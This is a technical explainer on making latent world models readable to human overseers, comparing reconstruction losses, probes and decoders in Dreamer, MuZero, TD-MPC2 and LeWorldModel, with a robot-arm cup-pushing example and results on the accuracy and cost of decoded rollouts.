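# Training latent world models so that people can read their predictions

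## What is a latent world model, and when can people read it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early one, a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulations such a module generates. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from there to current systems for games, robots and driving. People now use the term loosely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls it a buzzword, and defines it as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

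A latent world model makes these predictions in an internal code. One network compresses what the camera shows into a vector of numbers, the latent, and another network predicts the next vector. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the two steps as

$$z_t = \phi(h_t), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $z_t$ is the latent and $a_t$ is the next action. Kim reserves the name for models whose latent summarizes more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts the future, and reflects what the agent does.

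This process need not produce any pictures or sentences, so an agent can choose an action because of a predicted outcome that no person can read. Researchers have tried to prevent this during training by adding losses for reconstructing observations, using labels for physical quantities, restricting latents to human concepts, giving each object a separate latent, and adding regularizers with a mathematical guarantee. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from small models of games and simulated robot tasks.

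### A cup, a glass and three pushes

A robot arm at a table has to push a cup to a mark on the far side, and a glass stands near the cup. The arm has three candidate pushes: a long path around the glass, a short path close to it, and a quick shove.

The encoder turns the camera image into a latent, $z_1$. The predictor (many papers call it the dynamics network) computes $z_2$ from $z_1$ and the first small movement of the long push. It then computes $z_3$ from $z_2$ and the second movement, and so on to the end of the push. This chain of predicted latents is a rollout. The predictor also computes a rollout for each of the other two pushes, starting from the same $z_1$, before the arm moves. A planner then scores each rollout, and the arm carries out all or the first part of the push with the best score. The camera then takes a new image, and the planner plans again.

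Real planners consider many more than three options. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of this kind, with 15 million parameters. Its encoder reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. A rollout has five steps, each covering five movements. The planner uses the cross-entropy method: it draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best scores, and draws 300 new ones that resemble those 30. On the task with the longest search, it repeats this up to 30 times. One plan can thus involve 9,000 rollouts, and the whole search takes less than a second. Nobody will watch that many, so an overseer could reasonably hope to read only the winning rollout and perhaps a few that nearly won.

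Now suppose the overseer has a decoder, a network that turns a latent back into an image. For the long way round, the decoded rollout is five pictures in which the cup circles the glass and stops on the mark. For the short push, the third picture shows the rim of the cup against the glass, and the fifth shows the glass on its side and the cup on the mark. For the shove, the last picture shows the cup beyond the mark. These pictures show a prediction that may be wrong, but the overseer can still use them to stop the short push before the arm moves. If the planner scored the short push highest, the overseer has also learned something about the planner's scoring.

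Without a decoder, the overseer has only three tables, each with five rows and 192 columns, and three scores, say 4.1 for the long way, 3.8 for the short way and 9.6 for the shove. Lower is better, so the arm takes the short way. The tables may contain information about the toppled glass, but the overseer has no way to find it.

### What the training objectives reward

Whether such a key exists depends a good deal on the loss, the quantity that training makes small. Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and co-workers, has a decoder built in. In the version that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, the latent has two parts: $h_t$, a running memory of the past, and $z_t$, which encodes the present observation $x_t$. From the pair, small networks predict the reward $r_t$, a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode goes on,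 and the observation itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t).$$

The term with $x_t$ is the reconstruction loss. It is small when the decoded image resembles the true one. The full objective adds two more terms at every time step,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}},$$

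where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the predictor to match the latent that the encoder will compute from the next image, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ nudges the encoder towards latents that are easy to predict. An encoder that ignored its input would satisfy both of these terms perfectly. It would do badly on reconstruction, because nothing could redraw the table from an empty latent, and Hafner and co-workers give this as the decoder's purpose: it keeps the representation informative. *MuDreamer* (2024), a proposal to do without the pixel loss, describes its effect in the same way, as forcing what the observations contain through the hidden state. In the cup example both the cup and the glass take up pixels, so both have a claim on the latent.

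Hafner and colleagues decode such rollouts. They give the model five images and a list of actions, then print the 45 frames it predicts. But when Dreamer acts, a separate network called the actor picks each movement directly, without comparing possible pushes. The actor learned to do this earlier, from imagined rollouts of 16 steps. To see what the model predicts for a given push, an overseer therefore has to run a separate rollout and decode it.

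MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, has no decoder at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it on

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k) \,\right] + c\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The model predicts a reward $r$, a value $v$ and a distribution over moves $p$ for each of $K$ steps ahead (five in MuZero's training runs). The loss compares these with the observed reward $u$, an estimate $G$ of the total reward to come, and the distribution over moves $\pi$ produced by a tree search. The last term of the loss only keeps the network's weights small. The goal of this kind of model is value equivalence, which means that the rewards along a path through the model should add up to the same total as the rewards along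 the real path. MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari games and matched its predecessor AlphaZero at the board games without being given their rules.

Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require the hidden state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, to match the true state of the environment, or to have any prescribed meaning, and they consider this an advantage. In the table example, if the reward depends only on whether the cup reaches the mark, the glass affects the loss only if it gets in the cup's way. A latent with no information about whether the glass is standing could then be a perfect solution, and no decoder could recover the broken glass from the rollout.

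TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for controlling simulated robots, comes close to this design. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) train it to predict rewards and values, and to minimize the distance between the next latent it predicts and the encoding of the actual next observation. They leave out a decoder, even though images supply a rich training signal, because predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and doing it well does not necessarily produce good control. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes TD-MPC2 as one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

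LeWorldModel drops the rewards as well. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, a type of model that LeCun proposed in 2022 and that learns to predict the latent of the next observation in place of the observation. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

$\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent, $z_{t+1}$ is the encoder's latent for the real next image, and $Z$ is a batch of latents. With the prediction term alone, training would collapse, because the encoder could map every image to the same vector. The prediction would then always be right, but the latent would be useless. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the distribution of the latents towards a standard Gaussian, which a single repeated vector cannot resemble. It projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions, uses a statistical test to measure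 how far each projection is from a Gaussian, and averages the results. The weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.1.

Since there is no reward, the user specifies the task with a picture, which in the example is a photograph of the table with the cup on the mark. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal latent $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions that minimize $\|\hat z_H - z_g\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the last latent of the rollout and the goal. The scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 9.6 above would be distances of this kind. If the glass stands upright in the photograph, toppling it should increase the distance, by an amount that depends on how much of the code the encoder happened to use to represent glasses.

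Neither MuZero's loss nor LeWorldModel's loss favors a latent space in which one particular number gives, say, the position of a cup. Suppose we rotate the latent space of a trained LeWorldModel, so that each of the 192 numbers becomes a mixture of all the old ones, and have the predictor undo the rotation on its input and redo it on its output. Rotation changes neither distances nor a standard Gaussian distribution, so both terms of the loss stay the same, up to the randomness of the projections. The model's plans also stay the same, but the numbers a person would see are all different. MuZero's latent space is even less constrained, because its loss tolerates any reversible recoding that the surrounding networks can undo, not just rotations.

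Dreamer's individual latent numbers are just as arbitrary, for the same reason. The reconstruction loss only trains a decoder to reconstruct observations from them and pushes the encoder to keep the information the decoder needs.

LeCun argues against pixel-level reconstruction because it wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant visual detail. Kim agrees to the extent that capacity is limited and the details don't matter for action. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory accepts that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but replies that reconstruction quality is a good way to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. Engineers can use this to debug a model, and it is the main reason an overseer would want reconstructions.

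Well-funded laboratories have adopted LeCun's approach. AMI Labs, the Paris company he founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). It is building world models based on JEPA for industry, robotics and health care (Patience, *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, 2026), so models trained without a decoder may soon be planning actions around people.

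### Probes, and decoders that come late

People can sometimes partly read a latent even when the training loss doesn't reward readability, as in LeWorldModel. Researchers usually test this with a probe. After training, they freeze the model, collect latents for images in which they know some quantity, such as the position of the cup, and fit a small model that predicts the quantity from the latent. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the latent's 192 numbers. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also find information that a weighted sum can't recover.

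The common measure of success is R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

with $y_i$ the true values, $\hat y_i$ the probe's estimates and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always answering with the average scores 0. High values can mislead. If the cup's position varies across the table with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of one centimetre, and an R² of 0.90 leaves about three. When the short push clears the glass by two centimetres, the first probe can tell a near miss from a collision and the second cannot. Some papers report the correlation $r$ between estimates and true values instead. Its square is the most that R² can be for the same estimates, so a correlation of 0.90 means an R² of 0.81 at best.

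Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on a simulated arm that moves a cube. A linear probe recovered the cube's position with a correlation of 0.997, but the gripper's rotation angle with a correlation of only 0.124. A nonlinear probe reached only 0.213 for the angle. From DINO-WM, a rival model whose encoder other researchers had pretrained on about 124 million images, a nonlinear probe recovered the angle with a correlation of 0.917, so the images did contain it. LeWorldModel had evidently not kept the angle in any form the probes could use. Someone overseeing the cup-pushing arm might therefore learn where the cup will go but not whether the gripper will swing into the glass.

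A linear probe can give a weak result even when the latent contains the information. In a simple navigation task, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from DINO-WM with a correlation of 0.824, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.999. A strong result shows that a quantity is recoverable, but not that the planner relies on it. Researchers also usually fit probes on latents that the encoder computed from real images, whereas the overseer wants to read latents that the predictor computed for a future that has not happened. Because errors build up along a rollout, a good R² on the present moment is little evidence of accuracy at the fifth predicted step, which has to be measured separately.

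Maes and colleagues fitted a whole decoder to LeWorldModel in the same way, training a network to turn the 192 numbers back into an image without updating the world model. In the task of pushing a block on a flat surface, the decoded rollouts followed the real motion closely. With the cube and the arm, they kept the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube but lost the gripper's orientation at longer horizons, consistent with the probe results.

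A decoder trained later on a frozen latent doesn't affect the agent's performance, because the model stays unchanged, but it can only recover information the latent already contains. A constraint imposed during training uses the error from a decoder or probe to adjust the encoder, and sometimes the predictor, so that the latent becomes easier to read. For example, if a frozen latent doesn't contain the gripper's angle, a late decoder will still draw a gripper, at some angle that was common in its training images. A training constraint on the angle pushes the encoder to store the true one. This may displace other information the agent needed, so constraints, unlike late decoders, can reduce the agent's performance.

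### What counts as a cost

The capability drop from a constraint is how much worse a model performs a task when trained with the constraint than without it, using the same backbone (the main network architecture), training data and planner. Maes and colleagues ran one such comparison on Push-T, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The success rate was 96% without a reconstruction loss and 86% with one.

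The definition has to be this strict because choices unrelated to readability change the results just as much. On the same task, success fell from 96% to 78% when Maes and co-workers switched off dropout, a routine technique that disables random parts of a network during training. It fell to about 81% with a smaller predictor and to about 87% with a larger one. These are averages over three training runs that differ by several percentage points. A five-point gap between two models from different laboratories is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of a decoder that only one of them has.

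Many published comparisons are of that loose kind. TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3 across 104 control tasks, but this doesn't show that reconstruction hurt DreamerV3, because TD-MPC2 plans at every step while Dreamer acts from a trained actor, and the two differ in architecture and in most of their losses. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares a Dreamer with reconstruction to two versions without it, which is much closer to a fair test. The auxiliary predictors and loss weights still differ, and the paper cautions that its result compares representation strategies and does not isolate the effect of one loss.

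A constraint on the latent can have drawbacks besides lower performance. Some constraints need labels, such as the exact position of every cup, which a simulator supplies automatically but somebody has to measure in a real kitchen. A probe also needs labels, but the world model can be trained without them. A constraint may also require more compute. LeWorldModel trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, largely because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens. A constraint that required a much larger latent would lose some of that speed. Finally, a constraint may work only in certain environments, such as those where the camera sees the whole table or the designer knows in advance how many objects there are. This limitation does not affect the success rate on a benchmark that meets the restriction.

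## What does a decoder trained with the model let people see?

A reconstruction loss is the easiest constraint to add. It needs no labels, because the model's predicted image can be compared with the next camera image. Dreamer already includes such a loss. MuZero is the more revealing case, because its own losses train it only to predict rewards, values and moves, so its latent need not keep any other information. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero, trained the two together on five games, and examined the decoded images.

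### How the decoder enters MuZero's training

Training starts from a recorded stretch of play. The encoder turns the observation $o_t$ into a latent $s_t$, and the predictor then applies the recorded actions one after another. Write $s_{t+k}^{(k)}$ for the latent it reaches after $k$ steps, with $s_t^{(0)} = s_t$. The decoder $d$ turns each of these latents into a picture, $\hat o_{t+k}^{(k)} = d(s_{t+k}^{(k)})$, and the decoder loss compares each picture with what the game really showed at that moment:

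$$L_d = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\, \hat o_{t+k}^{(k)}\big).$$

These experiments use $K = 5$, so every starting point yields six pictures. The first depends only on the encoder and the decoder, and the other five also depend on the predictor. The gradient of the error in the picture for $k = 3$ passes back through the decoder, three applications of the predictor and the encoder, so all three networks change.

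The full loss has one more new term:

$$L = L_\mu + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c, \qquad L_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^c\big(s_{t+k},\, s_{t+k}^{(k)}\big).$$

$L_\mu$ is MuZero's ordinary loss for policy, value and reward, and $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ weight the added losses. $L_c$, the state-consistency loss, pulls the predicted latent towards the latent that the encoder computes from the real later observation.

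Ordinary MuZero does not require the encoder and the predictor to produce matching latents for the same situation. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* (Scholz, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which the encoder could use only the first half of the latent's numbers and the predictor only the second half. If both versions give the right rewards and values, the loss is just as low, but a decoder has to learn two codes. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plotted the latents of trained agents and found that those from the encoder and the predictor can diverge. Both groups wanted steadier planning more than readable pictures, and Scholz and colleagues noted that the decoder can be discarded after training.

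### What the pictures show

The five games were Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (where a player wins by getting five stones in a row) on a 15×15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Guei and colleagues set $\lambda_d$ to 1 for the board games and to 25 for Atari, where the images are harder to draw. They used the consistency loss only for Atari. The Atari encoder receives the last eight frames, but the decoder draws only the current one, so even a perfect picture would not show which way a ball is moving.

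They first decoded latents straight from the encoder, before any prediction. For positions from the last rounds of self-play, the decoded images showed the stones in the right places in both board games and mostly matched the outlines in the Atari games. However, the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Positions from the first rounds of self-play, which the finished model no longer encountered, came out worse. Blurry stones appeared on empty points, and bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball became faint or disappeared.

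Then they decoded predictions 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. In Go and Gomoku the pictures were good for small numbers of steps but had blurred by step 20. In the Atari games mistakes accumulated faster, mostly in small moving objects: Pac-Man and the ghosts, the ball in Pong, the paddle in Breakout, and the digits of the score. The five prediction steps used in training seem to matter. When Guei and colleagues projected whole sequences of decoded Atari frames onto their main directions of variation, predictions made from five steps earlier still followed the real game, but those made from the opening frame did not. The board-game sequences followed the real game in both cases, with some mistakes.

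| Game | Decoder weight | With decoder | Without decoder | Main fault in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 1089 Elo | 1000 Elo | blur by step 20 |
| Gomoku | 1 | 1049 Elo | 1000 Elo | a few wrong, blurry stones |
| Breakout | 25 | 359 | 383 | no ball |
| Ms. Pacman | 25 | 4529 | 3733 | Pac-Man and ghosts unclear |
| Pong | 25 | 19.7 | 20.1 | blurred ball |

The two versions of each game differ only in $\lambda_d$, which makes this a properly matched comparison, but there was only one training run for each. An advantage of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games. Over the 200 games played, luck in the games themselves would rarely produce that much. Differences between training runs easily could. Guei and colleagues also trained Go models with other loss weights, all with a decoder, and their ratings ran from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend. Doubling $\lambda_d$ from 1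 to 2, with no consistency loss, lowered the rating by 141 points. So the Go result is no reason to think that a decoder improves play, and the Breakout result is equally weak evidence that it does harm. (Other experiments bear more directly on that question.)

The Breakout runs contain one hint that making predictions readable hurts play. With the consistency loss on, the agents scored 384 and 382 at decoder weights of 1 and 15, about the same as the baseline, but most of their pictures were wrong. At weights of 25 and 35 the pictures were much better, but both agents scored 359, about 6% lower. Without the consistency loss, however, the best score came at the highest weight, so the drop may well be chance. Large weights also made training less stable. Occasional spikes in the decoder loss damaged both the play and the pictures, and Guei and colleagues had to clip the decoder's gradients.

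### Why the ball vanishes

The missing ball follows from the way a pixel loss counts. Suppose the loss is the average squared error over a frame of 96 by 96 pixels, which is 9,216 pixels, and the ball covers 8 of them. The ball then makes up 8/9,216 of the frame, or 0.087%. If it differs from the background by a brightness $c$, leaving it out adds

$$\frac{8}{9216}\,c^2 \approx 0.00087\,c^2$$

to the loss. Getting every pixel of the frame wrong by 2.9% of $c$ would add just as much. Training can therefore gain as much by correcting a barely visible error in the overall shade as by drawing the ball. A larger $\lambda_d$ doesn't change this proportion, because it multiplies the ball and the background alike.

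Uncertainty makes it worse. Suppose the model has narrowed the ball's position down to ten equally likely places that don't overlap. Drawing no ball gives a total squared error of $8c^2$. Drawing a sharp ball in one of the places gives no error one time in ten and $16c^2$ otherwise (8 pixels wrongly lit and 8 wrongly dark), for an average of $14.4c^2$. The best picture has ten smudges, each at a tenth of the ball's brightness, and an error of $7.2c^2$. So a nearly empty screen minimizes the loss, and a clear guess is the worst of the three options. Ghosts in Ms. Pacman, whose turns are hard to predict, should blur for this reason as the rollout gets longer.

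A decoder can leave out the ball however much the ball matters to the game. In Breakout, the player loses a life by missing the ball, so MuZero's value loss strongly trains the encoder to keep track of it. The agent whose pictures had no ball still averaged 359 points, and it chose its moves using only information that had passed through the latent. The latent must therefore have contained the ball's position, or at least enough about it to put the paddle in the right place, even though the decoder didn't draw it. In the robot arm example, a thin-stemmed glass at the edge of the image could disappear in the same way, and an overseer who approved the push because the table looked clear would be making a mistake that the planner might not have made.

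### How the search copes with wrong latents

MuZero plays well even with predictions that decode into nonsense. Its planner, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations and judges a move by the average of the values predicted in the branch below it. If the true value of move $i$ is $\mu_i$ and the model's error at the $t$-th visit is $\delta_{i,t}$, the search works with

$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \delta_{i,t},$$

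where $n_i$ is the number of visits. Errors that scatter around zero cancel out. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that single predicted values got worse with depth but that averages over 15 or 30 steps were much more accurate. In Gomoku the errors stopped growing. In Pong averaging made no difference, because the values were off by a limited amount in a steady direction. An offset like that does little harm if it is about the same for every move.

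They also decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku. MuZero searches without the rules of the game, so the tree included stones on occupied points and moves after a player had won. The decoded images of these positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. This tolerance has limits. Go and Gomoku agents got stronger with more search, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the values had accumulated.

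In the board-game matches, the search runs 400 simulations per move and reaches an average depth of about 15 steps, three times as far as the model was trained to predict. A blurry picture at that depth doesn't mean the move is bad. Even a clear picture of the expected line of play doesn't fully explain why the search chose a move, because the move's score is an average over many positions, most of them outside that line. Guei and colleagues have published the trained models with their decoders, so others can examine more search trees than the one in the paper.

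### Decoders fitted after training

An alternative is to fit a decoder to the latents after the world model is trained, without changing the model, as Maes and colleagues did with LeWorldModel. This is now common practice. *H-JEPA* (2026), a hierarchical relative of LeWorldModel, uses such a decoder only for visualization. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does the same with features from V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, and trains the decoder on recordings of real robot arms.

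Picture quality varies a great deal, even for the same kind of model. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, fitted a decoder to each of two published LeWorldModels. One model was for TwoRooms, where a dot has to get through a doorway, and the other was for Push-T. They compared each decoder's error with that of the mean image, which is what a decoder would draw if it ignored the latent. The error was 324 times smaller than the mean image's for TwoRooms, but only 3.7 times smaller for Push-T on fresh frames. The R² over pixels was about 0.997 for TwoRooms and 0.73 for Push-T. Bansal and colleagues use the Push-T pictures to locate the block and the pusher, and warn against treating the blur in them as evidence about the world model.

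The warning is sound, because the latent contains more than those pictures show. Maes and colleagues fitted a nonlinear probe to LeWorldModel on Push-T, and it recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.999 and its angle with 0.990. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) gives simpler evidence of this. It shows the same held-out frame decoded at several stages of the decoder's training. The picture became steadily more accurate although the latents were frozen throughout, so the early blur must have come from the decoder.

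*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) reports much better pictures for Push-T. Its decoder reached a structural similarity of 0.991 on latents of real frames and 0.983 on predicted ones, where 1 means the images are identical. However, most of a Push-T frame is blank background, so a decoder can score high by getting the background right. LePlanner's test is stricter because it compares pictures against the mean image, which already contains the background.

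These late decoders do not show how much training the decoder jointly improved MuZero's pictures. The natural control would have been a decoder fitted to a finished MuZero that had never had a reconstruction loss, but Guei and colleagues did not train one. Their Breakout runs do not replace that control. The pictures improved with $\lambda_d$, but a higher weight both speeds up the decoder's own learning and increases the pressure on the encoder, and either could explain the improvement.

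### Telling decoder error from model error

A decoded picture of the future may be wrong because the encoder dropped something, the predictor got the future wrong, or the decoder rendered a good latent badly. Bansal and colleagues separate some of these errors with three rows of images. The top row shows the real frames, the middle row shows the same frames encoded and then decoded, and the bottom row shows the decoded rollout. Differences between the top two rows come from the encoder or decoder, so only the further gap between the middle and bottom rows is evidence of a prediction error. In one TwoRooms episode, the top two rows matched throughout, but in the bottom row the dot got stuck at a wall that the real dot passed through, so the predictor was wrong, although the episode still succeeded. On Push-T, the middle row was already blurry. The Breakout ball was also lost at this stage,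 before any prediction took place.

Some blur does come from the latent. Caselli and colleagues added a second planner to LeWorldModel that picks intermediate goals in latent space, and many of these goals decoded into diffuse shapes. A separate measurement also showed that the latents were less accurate. The first predicted goal's squared error against the true latent was about four times as large as when they fed in actions from real recordings. Restricting the search to actions resembling the recorded ones made the pictures sharper and raised the success rate on goals 50 steps away from 39% to 49%.

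A sharp picture can also mislead. Caselli and colleagues trained their decoder partly on predicted latents, with the true future frame as the target. If the predictor always puts the block slightly too far to the left, the decoder can learn to draw it slightly further to the right. The picture then matches reality, but the planner still uses the uncorrected latent. The same problem can occur with $L_d$ in MuZero for every $k \geq 1$, although there the gradient also reaches the predictor and can correct it. For an overseer who wants to know what the planner is working from, a decoder trained only on encoded real frames is safer, even if its pictures look worse.

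Decoders also fill gaps with whatever was common in training. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added a moving dot and a sliding bar to Push-T as distractors. A linear probe on their model's latent recovered the task state with an R² of 0.81 and the distractors' positions with an R² of 0.00. Unless a nonlinear decoder can find what the probe missed, it has to place the bar without any information about its position. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which a model given a maze it has never seen may redraw it with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a different maze from its training data. The picture is crisp, and every rollout that follows starts from the wrong walls.

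The three-row comparison would expose this, but it needs the real frames, and for a plan that the agent has not yet carried out there are none. As *MEND* (2026) puts it, "nothing flags the error until the true future is known." Hansen and Wang propose a check that works earlier. They decode the predicted latent $\hat z$, encode the resulting picture again, and measure how far the result has moved:

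$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z)) \rVert.$$

A latent that matches no frame the model can represent should change a lot on this round trip. In their 350-million-parameter model, trained on 200 simulated control tasks, $u_r$ rose with the actual error of the rollout across 9,000 held-out sequences, after they controlled for the amount of movement in each scene. But $u_r$ can still be small when the mistake is coherent. If the encoder has turned the new maze into the latent of a familiar one, the picture of the familiar maze will encode back to nearly the same latent. A person can catch that error in the first frame by comparing it with the camera image, but if the walls change later in the rollout, there is no camera image to compare.

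## Does a reconstruction loss help or harm the agent?

Training a decoder jointly with a world model gives people pictures to look at, but it also changes the model and therefore the agent that uses it. This change helped the agent in some experiments and harmed it in others. LeWorldModel pushed a block less reliably with a reconstruction loss, while a robot agent built on nearly the same model learned more with one. The effect seems to depend largely on how much of the image is irrelevant to the task and on whether anything else trains the latent to be informative.

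### Two effects of one gradient

Suppose the cup-pushing arm receives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. Early in training, almost every frame has a reward of 0, so a reward predictor that always outputs 0 is nearly always right, and its rare errors give the encoder very little to learn from. A reconstruction loss gives the encoder far more. If the image has 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels, each frame supplies 12,288 target values, and some of them change whenever the cup moves.

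*MuDreamer* contains something close to a controlled test of this. Its agent is a version of DreamerV3 that learns its latent by predicting the value function and the previous action, without reconstruction. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, MuDreamer scored 823 and DreamerV3 scored 819 when the reward rose gradually. When rewards were sparse but the cart and pole looked the same, MuDreamer scored 582 and DreamerV3 scored 793. These are averages over three training runs on only one task, but the difference is in the direction the argument implies.

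*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained several world models on recorded data without any reward or task information, then used them to plan towards a goal image. TD-MPC2, which normally relies on rewards and values to shape its latent, failed every trial on all four tasks measured by success rate. DreamerV3, which still had its reconstruction loss, succeeded in all trials on two navigation tasks, in 64% with a two-joint arm and in 30% on Push-T. The two models differ in many other ways, but TD-MPC2's failure on all four tasks is hard to attribute to details of architecture.

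A simplified model makes precise LeCun's objection that reconstruction wastes capacity. Suppose that the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$ are both linear and that the latent has $d$ numbers. The lowest error they can reach is

$$\min_{E,D}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|x - DEx\|^2 = \sum_{i>d}\lambda_i ,$$

where $x$ is the image minus the average image, and $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. The best latent keeps the $d$ directions in which the pixels vary most, whatever the task is. On a plain table, the cup and the glass cause most of the variation, so both get in. If a television is playing behind the table, its picture can use up all $d$ places. Real encoders are nonlinear, and Dreamer's encoder also learns from rewards, so the formula exaggerates. It does suggest where to look for harm: in scenes with a lot of irrelevant movement, and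 in tasks that depend on very small objects.

### Cluttered scenes and tiny objects

With plain backgrounds, removing reconstruction made little difference. Over 20 simulated control tasks, MuDreamer, which doesn't use reconstruction, averaged 784.7 and DreamerV3, which does, averaged 739.6. Two tasks with a four-legged robot account for 39 points of that 45-point gap. MuDreamer scored higher on ten tasks, lower on nine and the same on one.

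When videos of driving cars replaced the backgrounds, DreamerV3's average score fell to 83.6, while MuDreamer still averaged 517.0. Random actions score 47.9. In Cup Catch, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, DreamerV3 dropped from 957 to 28, slightly below the random score, while MuDreamer only dropped from 931 to 905. Two other agents without a pixel loss averaged 373 and 445 on the same tasks, so the advantage is not limited to MuDreamer's replacement losses. The gap of more than 400 points between MuDreamer and DreamerV3 is also far too large to be explained by the small number of training runs.

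DreamerV3's decoded images showed the background in detail but left out the robot's body. The agent's control also collapsed, so the body was probably missing from the latent too, unlike the ball that was missing from MuZero's Breakout pictures.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested small objects. They kept Dreamer's architecture and actor but replaced the reconstruction loss with

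$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2 .$$

$C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch, between feature $i$ of a linear projection of the latent and feature $j$ of the image encoder's output. The first sum makes each feature of the encoded image predictable from the latent. The second, with a small weight $\alpha$, discourages different features from carrying the same information. No term compares pixels, so an object's size on the screen does not directly set its weight in the loss.

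On the standard versions of the 20 control tasks, R2-Dreamer did about as well as DreamerV3. Morihira and colleagues then shrank the important objects in five tasks: the ball in Cup Catch to a twelfth of its size, the pole's width to a twentieth, and the target for a two-link arm to a third. On these versions, R2-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 over five training runs. It also beat TD-MPC2 and another decoder-free agent, both of which randomly shift their training images to stabilize learning. Adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer made it significantly worse on the tasks with tiny objects. So removing the decoder doesn't guarantee that the model will keep information about small objects, because the technique used in its place can also lose it.

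### Blocking the gradient

It is possible to have a decoder without any of these effects. During training, the decoder receives a copy of the latent through a stop-gradient, an operation written $\mathrm{sg}$ that passes numbers forward but no corrections back:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(\phi) + \big\| D_\psi(\mathrm{sg}(z_t)) - x_t \big\|^2 .$$

The second term has no gradient with respect to $\phi$, the parameters of the world model. It trains only the decoder's parameters $\psi$ to reconstruct observations, so the encoder and predictor learn exactly what they would have learned without the decoder. MuDreamer has an optional decoder of this kind. Zhou and colleagues get the same result by training their decoder separately, on latents from a frozen encoder.

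A blocked decoder is therefore equivalent to one fitted after training. It doesn't harm the agent or make the latent more readable. Its only drawback is the extra computation, which can matter. In Morihira and colleagues' code, removing Dreamer's decoder altogether cut a training run from 7.0 to 4.4 hours.

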